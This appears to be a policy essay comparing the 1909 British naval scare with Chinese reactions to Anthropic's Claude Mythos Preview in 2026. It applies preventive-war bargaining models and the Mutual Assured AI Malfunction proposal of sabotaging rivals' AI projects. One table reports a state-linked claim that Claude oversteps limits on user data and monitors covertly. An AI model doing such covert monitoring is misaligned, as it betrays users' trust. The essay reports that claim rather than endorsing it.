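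The suspicion that arms makers were behind the scare has a basis. H. H. Mulliner, who managed the Coventry Ordnance Works, had been sending the government reports about Krupp since 1906, and his firm would have profited from new orders. Arming All Sides' *Mulliner & The Big Navy Scare*, a campaigners' account, gives him a large part in the events of February 1909. In 1912 the Economist, in an article that a New Zealand newspaper reprinted as *The Naval Scare of 1909*, said that an annual panic had become an element of success in the trade. But the Admiralty knew Krupp was expanding before Mulliner first wrote, and Captain Henry Jackson, the Controller of the Navy, responded to him by asking for confirmation from an unprejudiced source. Officials were less careful with Dawson, whom they trusted because he had been one of them, although his employer also stood to gain from new orders.

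Seligmann makes a strong case that the Admiralty was sincere. McKenna had come there to cut spending and put his career at risk by demanding eight ships. A confidential naval intelligence paper from January 1913, long after anyone needed to frighten the cabinet, still gave the early contracts as fact. Whether the belief was reasonable is a separate question, and Seligmann concedes that the Admiralty consistently interpreted what it heard in the worst way. He thinks this was probably prudence, because the Admiralty had found that Tirpitz misled it once. That seems a good reason to order ships, since a Britain that lost control of the sea could have starved, but a much weaker reason to tell the King that the danger was certain.

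The scare raised Britain's dreadnought orders from two in 1908 to eight in 1909. Cabinet ministers who wanted to limit spending were willing to pay for four, the Admiralty first wanted six, and the Sea Lords let it be known that they would resign if the government ignored their warnings. *Surpassing the German Challenge* (Seligmann and Epkenhans, 2024) describes a crisis that divided both the parties and the cabinet. The government ordered four ships and reserved the right to order four more, which it did in July. Australia and New Zealand each paid for another. Winston Churchill, who had opposed the increase, later wrote that he and Lloyd George had been right about the figures for 1912 but wrong about "the deep tides of destiny", since war came in 1914 and the extra ships were useful. Their usefulness is an argument for having built them, but it doesn't show that the forecast was correct.

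Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, proposed that the two navies avoid such scares by exchanging building figures and letting each other's attachés see the ships in the yards. The German government would not agree in 1909, and further talks on exchanging information in 1910 and 1911 also ended without an agreement.

A single inspection might not have calmed anyone. An attaché who got into Schichau's yard in March 1909 would have seen a keel that should not have been there, and this accurate observation would have pointed him to the wrong conclusion. Only regular visits over a year or more would have shown him how slowly the armour arrived.

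### What Anthropic announced about Mythos

The second case began on 29 March 2026, when Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called an unreleased Anthropic model "a hacker's dream weapon" and reported that the company was privately warning American officials about it. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) confirmed most of this. Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model had combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine.

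Anthropic released the model only to a group of large companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). By then the first partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws.

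Few people in China doubted the jump, and an analyst there could check it more easily than the Admiralty could check Germany's shipbuilding in 1909. Anthropic described some of the flaws in detail after their owners had repaired them, so anyone could check them. For others it published a hash, a digital fingerprint that lets an author prove later what a document contained.

The company also attributed the model's hacking ability to its general skill at programming and reasoning. According to *Claude Mythos*, a collection of translated Chinese commentary from the newsletter ChinaTalk, the company had not deliberately trained some of the abilities. If that is true, any company that set out to sell a better programming assistant would also have ended up with a model that was better at hacking. The United States would then have been about equally likely to produce Mythos whether or not it had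 hostile intentions toward China, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

The way Anthropic released the model is more informative, but it supports both a hostile and a benign reading. A government planning to use Mythos for surprise attacks would have wanted to keep it quiet, and repairs to Linux protect Chinese servers too. But no Chinese company was among the launch partners, and until a flaw is repaired, those with access to the model may know of it while China does not. An analyst in Beijing looking for hostile purpose would also have noted Anthropic's statements that the United States and its allies must keep "a decisive lead" in AI, and that it was discussing the model's offensive and defensive capabilities with American officials.

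### Early reactions in China

Most of the Chinese technology press reacted without alarm or cynicism. ChinaTalk describes the mood as slightly grudging esteem, even though some Chinese users call Claude the "anti-China AI" because of the views of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. One technology outlet defended the decision to hold the model back.

The scepticism was mostly about money. Founder Park, a publication for entrepreneurs, imagined Amodei announcing that evil nations would soon have the same ability and that upright companies could wire him a payment, which it compared to collecting protection money. Another commentator noticed that the price was about two-thirds higher than for Anthropic's previous best model. More seriously, Founder Park also worried that trailing laboratories could no longer distil or even study the best models if nobody sold them.

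Security specialists were more worried. One researcher joked that if Anthropic's account was accurate, half the people in the trade should jump in a river, but he thought it made sense to let large companies repair their systems first. Analysts at the Chinese arm of the consultancy IDC were more pessimistic. Chinese banks, power companies and ministries run much of the software in which Mythos had found flaws, and Chinese security firms would have to find and repair those flaws without Mythos.

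At a closed meeting in Singapore in April, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic's staff to share Mythos, and they refused. TelecomLive's *'Chinese request' to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks* relays a New York Times report that the exchange alarmed the White House's National Security Council, and that American officials thought Beijing had almost certainly approved the request. China would have needed Mythos to protect its own systems and could also have used it to attack other people's, so the Americans could infer very little from the request about how China intended to use it.

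Others saw the danger as one both countries shared. Ten days after the announcement, Chinese and Western scientists, including the Turing Award winners Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, met in London. According to Tsinghua AIR (2026), a research institute at Tsinghua University, they warned in a joint statement that groups with little technical skill could acquire some state-level attack methods within a year, and asked governments to guard against this together.

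By the summer, it was hard to separate alarm about Mythos from commercial interest. OODA Loop's *China's cybersecurity industry needs its own Mythos model, 360 founder warns* reports that Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon". In June he launched a rival tool. He argued that Mythos would bring "one-way transparency", in which Americans could probe Chinese systems and China could not respond in kind, but Quartz (2026) also quotes his admission that Chinese models were 20 to 30 per cent behind in basic ability. it-daily's *AI vulnerability scanning* cites an analyst who doubts that his tool matches Mythos. Zhou may well have believed his warning, as Mulliner probably believed his, but Chinese officials had the same reason as the British in 1909 to want confirmation from someone without a commercial interest.

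DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that had never taken outside investment, raised $7.4 billion in June. Yang, Liu and Osawa report in The Information that Mythos changed the founder's mind about taking outside money, according to three people familiar with his thinking.

### What officials feared by August and September

On 4 August Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that officials in Beijing were growing anxious about Mythos. According to OODA Loop's summary, *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi*, the officials saw that such models could serve as an offensive weapon, and they wondered why Anthropic refused China access for normal purposes. They were also drawing up countermeasures in case Washington acted first, including sanctions on American AI companies. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* points out that such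 sanctions would cost Anthropic little, because it does not operate in China.

The same article correctly reports that in June Washington had thought Mythos dangerous enough to cut off foreign access entirely, but it leaves out how the order ended. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered the company's own non-American staff, and the company shut both models down for everybody. Digital Policy Alert (2026) records that the department withdrew the order on 30 June. Someone in Beijing who knew about the ban but not its withdrawal could easily think the US government was securing a new weapon. The whole episode looks more like a dispute between the government and Anthropic, whose tools the administration had also banned federal agencies from using. Jervis's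 warning about overestimating a rival's unity applies to Beijing's view of Washington as much as to Washington's view of Beijing.

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, described the official concern on 13 September in the journal of China's internet regulator. His article names Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in both Chinese and English, according to Stan (2026), *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*. Chen wrote that the two models marked a point at which AI was greatly speeding up the discovery of software flaws and the writing of malware, with serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. He gave no example of an attack and, according to Martin (2026), *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, did not accuse anyone of using either model against China.

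Chen also put political security, not cyberattack, first on his list of six risks. He feared that AI-written rumours and agitation could threaten the Communist Party's position.

| Who, and when | Fear of what the model can do | Claim about American aims |
|---|---|---|
| IDC's China analysts, April | Attacks on China become more covert and more efficient | None; they describe the effect of leaving Chinese firms out |
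| Li Yan, of a Chinese state-linked research institute, June | Such models could penetrate finance, energy, telecoms and defence | The limited release creates an "exclusive AI club" to preserve technological leadership |
| Zhou Hongyi, June | Americans could probe Chinese systems at will | None beyond that |
| Unnamed officials, August | Mythos could serve as an offensive weapon | They ask why Anthropic refuses China ordinary access |
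| Yuyuantantian, an account linked to state television, 30 August | Claude oversteps limits on user data and monitors covertly | Washington wants China to accept an order partly defined by American companies |
| Chen Yixin, September | Flaws become quicker to find and easier to turn into weapons | He criticises export controls and closed systems, and alleges no attack |

The middle column is on firm ground. Mythos could do what these people feared, on its maker's own account.

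The claims in the last column differ in kind from the British claim in 1909, since none of these people alleged that the United States had built Mythos to attack China. Li (2026), in *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives*, and the state television account, in a post that Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) describes, accuse Washington of wanting to keep China behind. No one has to infer that from a jump in capability, because Anthropic had published its wish for a decisive lead and Washington restricts the sale of advanced chips to China. Glaser and Kydd would ask whether Americans want the lead because they are afraid or because they mean to use it, and that question remains open.

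Amodei's answer is that they should be afraid. In an essay published the day before Chen's article, he warned that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world", according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). China's foreign ministry complained in reply of fear-mongering and confrontation, as Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) reports. Each side heard the other's fear as a threat, the step the spiral model depends on.

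Neither side said much about its own conduct. Anthropic's announcement lists China, Iran, North Korea and Russia as sponsors of cyberattacks and leaves out the United States. Chen did not mention China's offensive operations, which Beijing denies conducting. Donald Trump said that Xi had raised American attacks on China at their summit in May, and CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* quotes Trump telling reporters that "what they do, we do too." That remark probably matters more to Beijing than how Anthropic trained its model. Officials who already believe that America hacks China can see Mythos as a threat even if it was not designed as a weapon, as long as they expect American agencies to get to use it.

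Chen's article may in turn have worried Americans. He calls AI a new arena for rivalry among the major powers and wants China to use its ability to mobilise resources nationwide (translated in Cowhig, 2026, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*). An American analyst who suspects a Chinese crash programme could quote him. The US government fears a future Chinese system with the abilities of Mythos, according to The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports*, which previewed the two governments' talks on AI.

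### One hidden jump and one announced

Tirpitz concealed what he had done and Anthropic published what it had done, and both alarmed their rivals, though for different reasons. London had to guess at the size and cause of the jump, got both wrong, and took the concealment as evidence of purpose. Beijing knew the size and a plausible cause from the start and spent little time on either. Its officials worried about what the model could do to them. Publishing the details could not remove that worry, and may even have spread it to people who had never heard of OpenBSD.

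A's officials are somewhere between the two. They can test what B's model does, whereas the Admiralty could not test half-built ships, but they know no more about how B got it than the British government knew about Danzig.

Disclosure still had some value in 2026. Tirpitz admitted the 1909 contracts five months late, after denying them, and by then nobody in the Admiralty would believe the accurate part of what he said. Chen wrote a long official warning about Mythos without alleging a secret plan, perhaps because so little had been kept secret. But Chinese officials may say worse things in private, or they may have held back because Xi was due in the United States on 24 September and wanted a friendly atmosphere. The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons ahead of Xi's visit* reports such a wish.

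The Admiralty's forecast could be checked because it had a date, and by the spring of 1912 anyone could count ten ships. Beijing's fear has no such date and will probably be harder to check. Anthropic expected in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, and in November the House chairmen in Washington were already citing a Chinese model that built attack tools about as well as Mythos Preview. China will probably stop fearing Mythos itself fairly soon. But a year without a known incident would not rule out that American agencies had used it against China, since a government that used it well would try to avoid detection.

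## Judging how fast power is shifting and whether anyone gains by acting first

Even if A's cabinet knew for certain that B's leaders want only security, it could still see a reason to act soon. If B's chance of winning a war is about to rise, B will also be able to obtain more by threatening one, so A will be worse off next year whatever B intends today. This gives A a motive for preventive action, meaning attack or sabotage now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. The strength of the motive depends on how large the power shift will be and how quickly it will arrive.

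### Why two rational governments might fight

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treats war as a puzzle because fighting destroys things that both sides value, so both should prefer to agree on the likely outcome without fighting. Suppose A and B are dividing territory worth 100, B has a 30% chance of winning a war, and a war would destroy a fifth of the territory's value. Fighting is then worth 24 on average to B and 56 to A. Any peaceful division that gives B between 24 and 44 leaves both better off.

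Fearon argues that the usual explanations of war, including the security dilemma, do not show what stops rational leaders from finding such a division. If a frightened state attacks a neighbour that has armed, the security dilemma still does not explain why the two could not bargain first. He finds two answers convincing. Leaders know more than their rivals about their own strength and resolve, and they have reason to misrepresent both. They may also be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain, which is the commitment problem.

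Better information addresses only the first of these. The political scientist Robert Powell points out that in models where ignorance is the sole cause of war, a fully informed state always concedes enough to satisfy a dissatisfied rival. The history of 1939 does not fit such models. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell describes British leaders becoming more willing to fight as they understood Hitler better. A few days before the war, Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote that he did not see "any way of accommodating him". A's government could likewise spend months gathering good intelligence on B's motives and end up closer to war.

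### How large a shift makes fighting pay

A short calculation shows when the commitment problem leads to war. Suppose A and B divide a prize worth 1 every year. B would win a war with probability p today and p′ after its rise. The winner keeps the whole prize from then on, and the war lowers A's payoff by c every year, starting with the first. A values a benefit next year at δ times the same benefit this year, where δ is a little less than 1.

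- If A fights now, it gets 1 − p − c a year on average, which adds up to (1 − p − c) / (1 − δ).
- If A waits, the most B can offer this year is the whole prize, worth 1. From next year B is stronger and gives A only what A could get by fighting then, which is 1 − p′ − c a year. Waiting is worth 1 + δ(1 − p′ − c) / (1 − δ).

Comparing the two, A does better by fighting now when

δp′ − p > (1 − δ)c

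Take δ = 0.9, c = 0.2 and p = 0.3. If B's chance of winning is about to rise to 0.6, the left side is 0.24 and the right side is 0.02, so fighting pays. If it is about to rise only to 0.35, the left side is 0.015 and A should wait. (B cannot take more than the whole prize, so the formula holds only while 1 − p′ − c is at least zero.)

The speed of a shift matters as much as its size. If B's chance of winning climbs from 0.3 to 0.6 in ten yearly steps of 0.03, the left side is below zero at every step, so A never has a reason to fight. The total shift is the same as before, but B can now compensate A each year for the next year's small loss.

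Both governments would prefer that B promise A a decent share next year and keep its word, but nothing will hold B to the promise, so A gives it little weight. Fearon concludes that preventive war comes from this inability to commit, not from the growth of one side's power as such. A may start a preventive war even if it doesn't expect B to attack later, as long as it dislikes the peace that a stronger B could impose.

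Powell finds the same mechanism in two other situations. In the first, attacking first brings a large advantage, so whoever waits suddenly loses power. In the second, the thing in dispute is itself a source of power, as with Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967. Advanced chips are probably another example of the second, since if B wins a concession on chips, it can use them to press harder for the next one. Powell also describes a different route to war, in which a state decides that guarding against a threat indefinitely would cost more than trying to remove it. A finance minister could see an AI race with no end in sight that way.

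### Open arming and hidden arming

Power rarely shifts fast enough to cause a preventive war unless a government decides to make it shift. Kocher's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* identifies this as one of two new points in a 2014 article by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro. Japan and West Germany grew quickly in the 1980s without alarming Washington, because neither government turned its wealth into a powerful military. Iran was not gaining on the United States economically, but a decision to build nuclear weapons would have transformed its position.

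Debs and Monteiro also argue that such decisions take time to have an effect. A state that starts a nuclear programme may wait years for a weapon, and a stronger rival that sees the programme can strike before then. The state's leaders can foresee this, so they don't start. If arming is fully visible, the threat of preventive war should therefore deter it, and the war should never happen. But when the rival cannot see well, leaders are tempted to arm in secret, and the rival, knowing this, may attack a state that has no programme.

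A numerical example shows why A sometimes strikes by mistake. Suppose a strike leaves A 5 worse off but spares it a loss of 10 if B is secretly arming, and A cannot see what B does. B would arm if it were sure that A would never strike, and A would strike if it were sure that B was arming. Neither certainty can last, so B ends up arming half the time and A striking some of the time. Half of A's strikes then hit B when it was not arming.

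Debs and Monteiro's main historical case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. The Bush administration wrongly believed that Saddam Hussein had a nuclear programme. David Lake, another political scientist, objected that there was little uncertainty, since nearly everyone in the administration was convinced. His objection counts against the theory, but it makes the case more relevant to A, because a cabinet that has overlooked the innocent causes of a jump may also feel no uncertainty.

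The theory gave Kocher some comfort about the United States and China. China already had nuclear weapons, and he thought the only way left for it to shift power quickly was to build a navy that could operate worldwide, which Americans would see coming for decades. B's laboratories, by contrast, made up eight months of lost ground in three months without adding a building that A could photograph.

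The theory is also difficult to apply to AI because it assumes that a threat can persuade a government not to start. Companies in B would keep improving their models to win customers even if nobody in B's government cared about military power, so A may have to assume the effort will continue and ask only how soon it will succeed.

### Waiting while a rival catches up

Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, model this situation. One state has a new military technology and the other is trying to get it by research, trade or espionage. Each period there is some chance, λ, that it succeeds. Everything else resembles the calculation above, except that the state losing its advantage keeps more afterwards. It holds the whole prize until the technology spreads, and then gives up only enough to make fighting not worthwhile for its rival. If k is what a war costs B each year, A attacks when

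δλ × [(p′ − p) − (c + k)] > (1 − δ) × (p + c)

The left side is the loss A expects from B's success, minus what the war would cost both sides. The right side is what A gives up by fighting this year instead of next.

This changes the result from the simpler version, in which A clearly preferred to attack. With p = 0.3, p′ = 0.6 and war reducing each side's payoff by 0.2, the square bracket is negative, and A does not attack even if B is certain to succeed next year. Whether a large shift justifies a war therefore depends heavily on B's character, specifically how ruthlessly B would bargain once stronger.

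If war costs each side only 0.1, A attacks once λ passes 44 per cent. If the cost is 0.05, the cutoff is 19 per cent. A state far from success is safe for now, because its rival would rather delay the costs of war.

The delay gives the pursuer a chance to get lucky. If B's yearly chance of success rises from 10 to 20, 30 and then 45 per cent, and war costs each side 0.1, A holds back for three years and attacks in the fourth. By then there is about an even chance that B already has the technology. Bas and Coe think something like this happened to the United States. In June 1946 President Truman wrote himself a note that began "Get plenty of Atomic Bombs on hand—drop one on Stalin". Three years later the Soviet Union tested its own bomb, and he had done nothing to stop it. Historians stress that the country was unprepared for war or had moral qualms, and Bas and Coe add that American officials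 expected the Soviets to take much longer.

In this model, B has a strong incentive to hide its progress, because if A could watch each step, it would know exactly when B was about to succeed and would have the most reason to attack just then. A security-seeking B gains as much from concealment as an expansionist one, so secrecy about a programme's progress is weak evidence of what its owners want.

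Bas and Coe's other cases vary in how well they fit the model. In New Zealand in the early nineteenth century, Maori tribes that had bought muskets from European traders tried to destroy or enslave tribes that had none, and Bas and Coe attribute the first of these Musket Wars to preventive motives. They also argue that Israel's nuclear programme played a part in the Six-Day War of 1967, though they call the historical work behind this claim controversial. That war began before any country involved had a deliverable nuclear weapon. In the model, a war can start that early if one side expects the technology to favour its rival and expects a war once either has it.

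Once both sides have the technology, the reason for preventive war disappears, because the loss has already happened and fighting would only add to it. A's officials should therefore ask how much of the shift is still to come. B already has the stolen weights and can keep copies anywhere, so an attack on its data centres might slow B's use of the model but would not take the model away. Sabotage resembles what Bas and Coe call a limited attack, which does less damage than a war but may have to be repeated.

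### How an overlooked cause can tip the decision

Now suppose that acting against B would mean a loss of 5 for A, and would avert a loss of 10 only if B is expansionist. A can expect to gain by acting when the chance that B is expansionist exceeds 50 per cent. The officials who considered only a crash programme put that chance at 63 per cent, so they act, while those who also considered theft and luck put it at 43 per cent and hold back.

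The result is sensitive to the stakes.

| What A's officials assume | Belief needed before acting | At 43% | At 63% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting costs 5 and averts a loss of 10 if B is expansionist | 50% | Hold back | Act |
| The loss would be 12 | 42% | Act | Act |
| Acting would cost 7 | 70% | Hold back | Hold back |
| A security-seeking B would also use its new strength, at a cost to A of 4 | 17% | Act | Act |

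The last row reintroduces the commitment problem. If even a peaceful B would demand more once it was stronger, A loses something whether or not B is hostile, so its officials' assessment of B's motives hardly affects what they do.

The table leaves out the option of waiting to learn more. If three months of investigation would settle what B wants, and acting then would still avert 8 of the 10, waiting is worth 1.9 to the alarmed officials and acting at once is worth 1.3, so they should wait even though their belief that B is hostile is above the 50 per cent line. If acting after the delay would avert only 7, acting at once is very slightly better. In practice an investigation is more likely to reveal how B made its jump than what B wants, but proof of theft would lower their belief to about 30 per cent, which is below the line.

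How fast a government thinks power is shifting can matter more than its view of the rival. A cabinet that believes power is shifting by the week will act on evidence it would otherwise have checked.

### Could a lead in AI be decisive?

Governments had some idea of how much muskets or atomic bombs would change their chances in a war. For AI, p′ is mostly guesswork. At the top of the range is a decisive strategic advantage, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely.

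The usual argument that a small lead could become a huge one is that AI systems will take over AI research, with each generation speeding up work on the next. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a lead of "mere months" could then be decisive, because it might separate systems of roughly human ability from far superior ones. If he is right, A lost a potentially decisive advantage when its lead fell from nine months to one.

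In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that very advanced AI might well overwhelm an opponent who had only today's systems, but may give no such advantage over an opponent slightly behind. A decisive advantage would then require a large lead, which is hard to obtain. They also cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that states are unlikely to turn advances in AI quickly into military dominance.

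Nuclear weapons are a further obstacle. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Fearon argues that disarming a nuclear power would take a very complex operation that had to work the first time, without rehearsal under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, keep its command systems off any network and find other ways to deliver a warhead. Fearon expects that even a state with enormous economic and conventional military advantages could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. He worries more about AI putting weapons of mass destruction within reach of small groups.

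However, Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that even an unfounded fear of a disarming strike could prompt preventive action. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports exercises in which participants advised the American government on the day after someone had developed artificial general intelligence (AGI). Those who thought AGI gave an advantage to whoever moved first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

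Experts also disagree about whether a faster race is safer. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period in which nobody can tell how far the others have got, and that quicker and more open progress would shorten it. Miles Brundage considers speed dangerous. The Cold War rivals had years to develop concepts such as mutual assured destruction and to build contacts between their armed forces, whereas AI could shift the balance of power within weeks or months. The commitment problem supports Brundage's view unless the rivals advance together, because speed turns a manageable shift into one that B cannot compensate for.

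### Threats of mutual sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the prospect of preventive action to keep the peace. It defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and argues that any state close to having it alone would frighten its rivals into sabotage. The rivals might begin with covert cyberattacks on training runs and go as far as physical strikes on data centres. Knowing this, the paper argues, no state would dare to bid for dominance. It calls the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction.

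They believe this is already roughly how things stand between the AI powers, because such projects are easy to sabotage. To keep the arrangement stable, they recommend that governments tell each other in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and make them more transparent. They point out that governments have considered preventive attacks before, as when the United States seriously discussed crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

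MAIM depends on the logic of Debs and Monteiro, in which the threat of attack deters a state from arming if its rival can see it doing so. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) objects that rivals cannot see enough of each other's AI progress. Governments would mainly watch chips, computing power and data centres, but better algorithms can produce a leap with little change in any of them, as happened with DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. The article warns that if China stockpiled chips for an ordinary cloud computing service, American officials might mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and sabotage it. They might also miss a powerful new design and do nothing until it was too late.

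The article adds that a breakthrough could come faster than intelligence reports about it, and that a spy who can monitor a rival's work can usually steal it too. If each side knows the other might strike on poor information, each has a reason to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that governments must learn to tell dangerous projects from harmless ones. They hope AI tools will help verify which projects are dangerous once development needs fewer central facilities, but those tools do not exist yet.

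B's theft shows how serious the objection is. Nothing A would monitor under MAIM gave any warning, and B already had the model by the time A measured the jump.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* offers another criticism, arguing that there is no obvious threshold for an attack and that intelligence would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war. A state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck might also be able to prevent the strike.

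Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* collects arguments on both sides and gives partial answers. One is that threats can work without a clear line. Russia does not know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that none would. Another is that a state could start with cyberattacks and minor sabotage, which would show its rival where the limits lie before anyone fires a missile. These answers suit a slow build-up better than a sudden jump, because a government that learns of a jump afterwards has missed the stage at which a warning could have worked. Delaney accepts that a large algorithmic breakthrough in the United States could catch China off guard, though he thinks such a breakthrough would be surprising, given how steady progress has been.

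### How likely is a preventive attack?

Delaney breaks the MAIM argument into three steps and gives each a probability, assuming that the United States leads and China responds.

| Step | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | About 70% |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI development by at least six months | About 60% |
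| If so, the United States backs down and does not risk a world war | About 60% |

Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25 per cent chance that threats and attacks would hold the United States back. The same estimates imply a 17 per cent chance that China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down, the outcome most likely to lead to a wider war. These are one analyst's judgments, and many of the attacks he counts, such as hacking a training run or cutting cables, would fall well short of war.

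Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examine three scenarios and judge the probability of preventive war to be low in absolute terms. They consider such a war somewhat more likely to be fought to preserve a monopoly on artificial general intelligence than to prevent one, and a later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both findings. The second finding fits Bas and Coe's model, in which a state that alone holds a new weapon fights from the strongest position it will ever have, although Truman did not start a preventive war to keep the US nuclear monopoly.

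In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues gave several reasons to expect restraint. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, although that seems less likely now that the American and Chinese governments hold talks about AI. Cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine either country starting a war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might do so again if it could see that a rival's AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. Rendall and colleagues also think an AI race would increase the risk that a crisis over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, ends in war.

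The size of the stake explains much of the disagreement. If a war would do the two sides more harm than B's rise could ever do to A, no shift in power justifies it, and this is normally the case between nuclear powers. Patell and Guest point out that a government may think differently if it expects a rival's AI to threaten its country's survival. They add that the government would have to believe that a decisive advantage is possible, that the rival is about to get one, and that the rival would use it to destroy the country's independence. Doubt about any of these, or hope of catching up later, weakens the case for attacking. Promises of restraint might therefore help even if they are not completely convincing.

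Theft affects both countries' incentives to strike first. Delaney notes that a country that expects to keep stealing its rival's models has less need to attack, because no large gap will open. A's lead put B in more danger in January, when B trailed by nine months, than in April, when it trailed by one. A has lost most of its lead, but it never had a monopoly to defend. To judge whether they would gain anything by striking first, A's officials would most need an estimate of how much further B can advance with what it already has.

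## Responding before the cause is known

A's cabinet has to decide what to do while its officials are still arguing about how B caught up, and settling that might take months. The cabinet could reverse some of its options a week later with little harm, but it could never take back an attack. It makes sense to start with steps that help against either kind of B and that A would not regret if the cause turned out to be theft. The table lists the steps from easiest to hardest to undo.

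| A's response | If B is security-seeking | If B is expansionist | How it looks from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search A's own laboratories for theft | May clear B of a crash programme, and stops further losses | Stops further losses | Invisible, unless A publicises it |
| Ask B | Lets B explain, and tells it why A is alarmed | Probably produces a lie, and shows B how little A knows | Mildly accusing, and worse in public |
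| Watch B more closely | May calm A, though a failed search proves little | Gives earlier warning of B's next step | Spying, and perhaps preparation for sabotage |
| Strengthen defences | Costs money but threatens B little | Reduces what B could gain | Mostly harmless |
| Restrict exports | Confirms B's fear that A wants to hold it down | Slows B for a while | Punishment for catching up |
| Speed up A's own AI work | Restarts the race | Keeps A ahead, if B cannot copy the results | A country in the lead trying to get further ahead |
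| Sabotage B's data centres | Makes an enemy of a country that was not one | Buys time at the risk of war | An attack |

The order is rough. A cannot withdraw a question once B has heard it, and nobody would want to undo a software repair. Close monitoring can also alarm B more than new defences do, because an intruder who enters a computer network to watch it can often damage it too.

### Searching for theft first

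A search starts with A's own companies. Their security staff check who had access to the weights, whether any very large file left the network, and whether the logs have gaps. This takes skilled staff some weeks. B need not know about the search, because the evidence is in A. The search also tests whether B's jump came from stolen weights, the explanation that officials looking for hidden data centres are most likely to have overlooked.

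Suppose a search would detect a real theft 60 per cent of the time and never report a false one. On the earlier invented figures, there is a 41 per cent chance that theft caused the jump, so the search has about one chance in four of finding a theft. Finding one would lower A's belief that B is expansionist from 43 per cent to 30 per cent, while finding none would raise it to 47 per cent, since a crash programme would then be a more likely cause.

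Suppose that acting against B costs A 5 and averts a loss of 12 if B is expansionist. If the chance that B is expansionist is 43 per cent, the cabinet would narrowly choose to act. If it searched first, one time in four it would learn of the theft and hold back, which would leave it better off by 5 − 0.30 × 12 = 1.4. The search is therefore worth about 0.34 on average, and A should do it if it costs less than that and the delay does little harm.

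Officials who put the chance that B is expansionist at 63 per cent reached that figure because they did not consider theft. They therefore see little reason to order the search, although they need it most. A government could avoid this problem by making the search automatic whenever a rival's measured gain exceeds the forecast by a fixed margin, so that nobody has to suspect a theft first.

The other responses also work better after a search. If B's agents still have access to A's laboratories, speeding up A's research also speeds up B's.

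A clumsy search can do harm. If the police begin by questioning every employee born in B, word will soon get out and A may lose researchers it needs. Proof of theft could also make ministers angrier than the suspected data centres did, even though it clears B of the larger charge.

### Watching and defending

CNAS (2026), a research institute in Washington, recommends that the United States track both the inputs to artificial general intelligence and the performance of the leading systems. Only tracking performance would have detected B's jump. CNAS also recommends a scenario exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop a Chinese effort. A government can cancel an exercise, but Chinese officials who heard about this one might reasonably take it for a plan.

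A can build defences without knowing what B wants. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk*, argue that an all-out race is dangerous because each side expects the winner's advantage to be overwhelming and lasting. They propose making the American AI industry more resilient, drawing on what steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry. In the calculation above, defences that cut A's possible loss from 12 to 8 would raise the belief it needs before acting from 42 per cent to about 63 per cent, so A could tolerate much more doubt about B. But defences take time to build, so they help most if A began before the jump.

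### Restricting chips and speeding up

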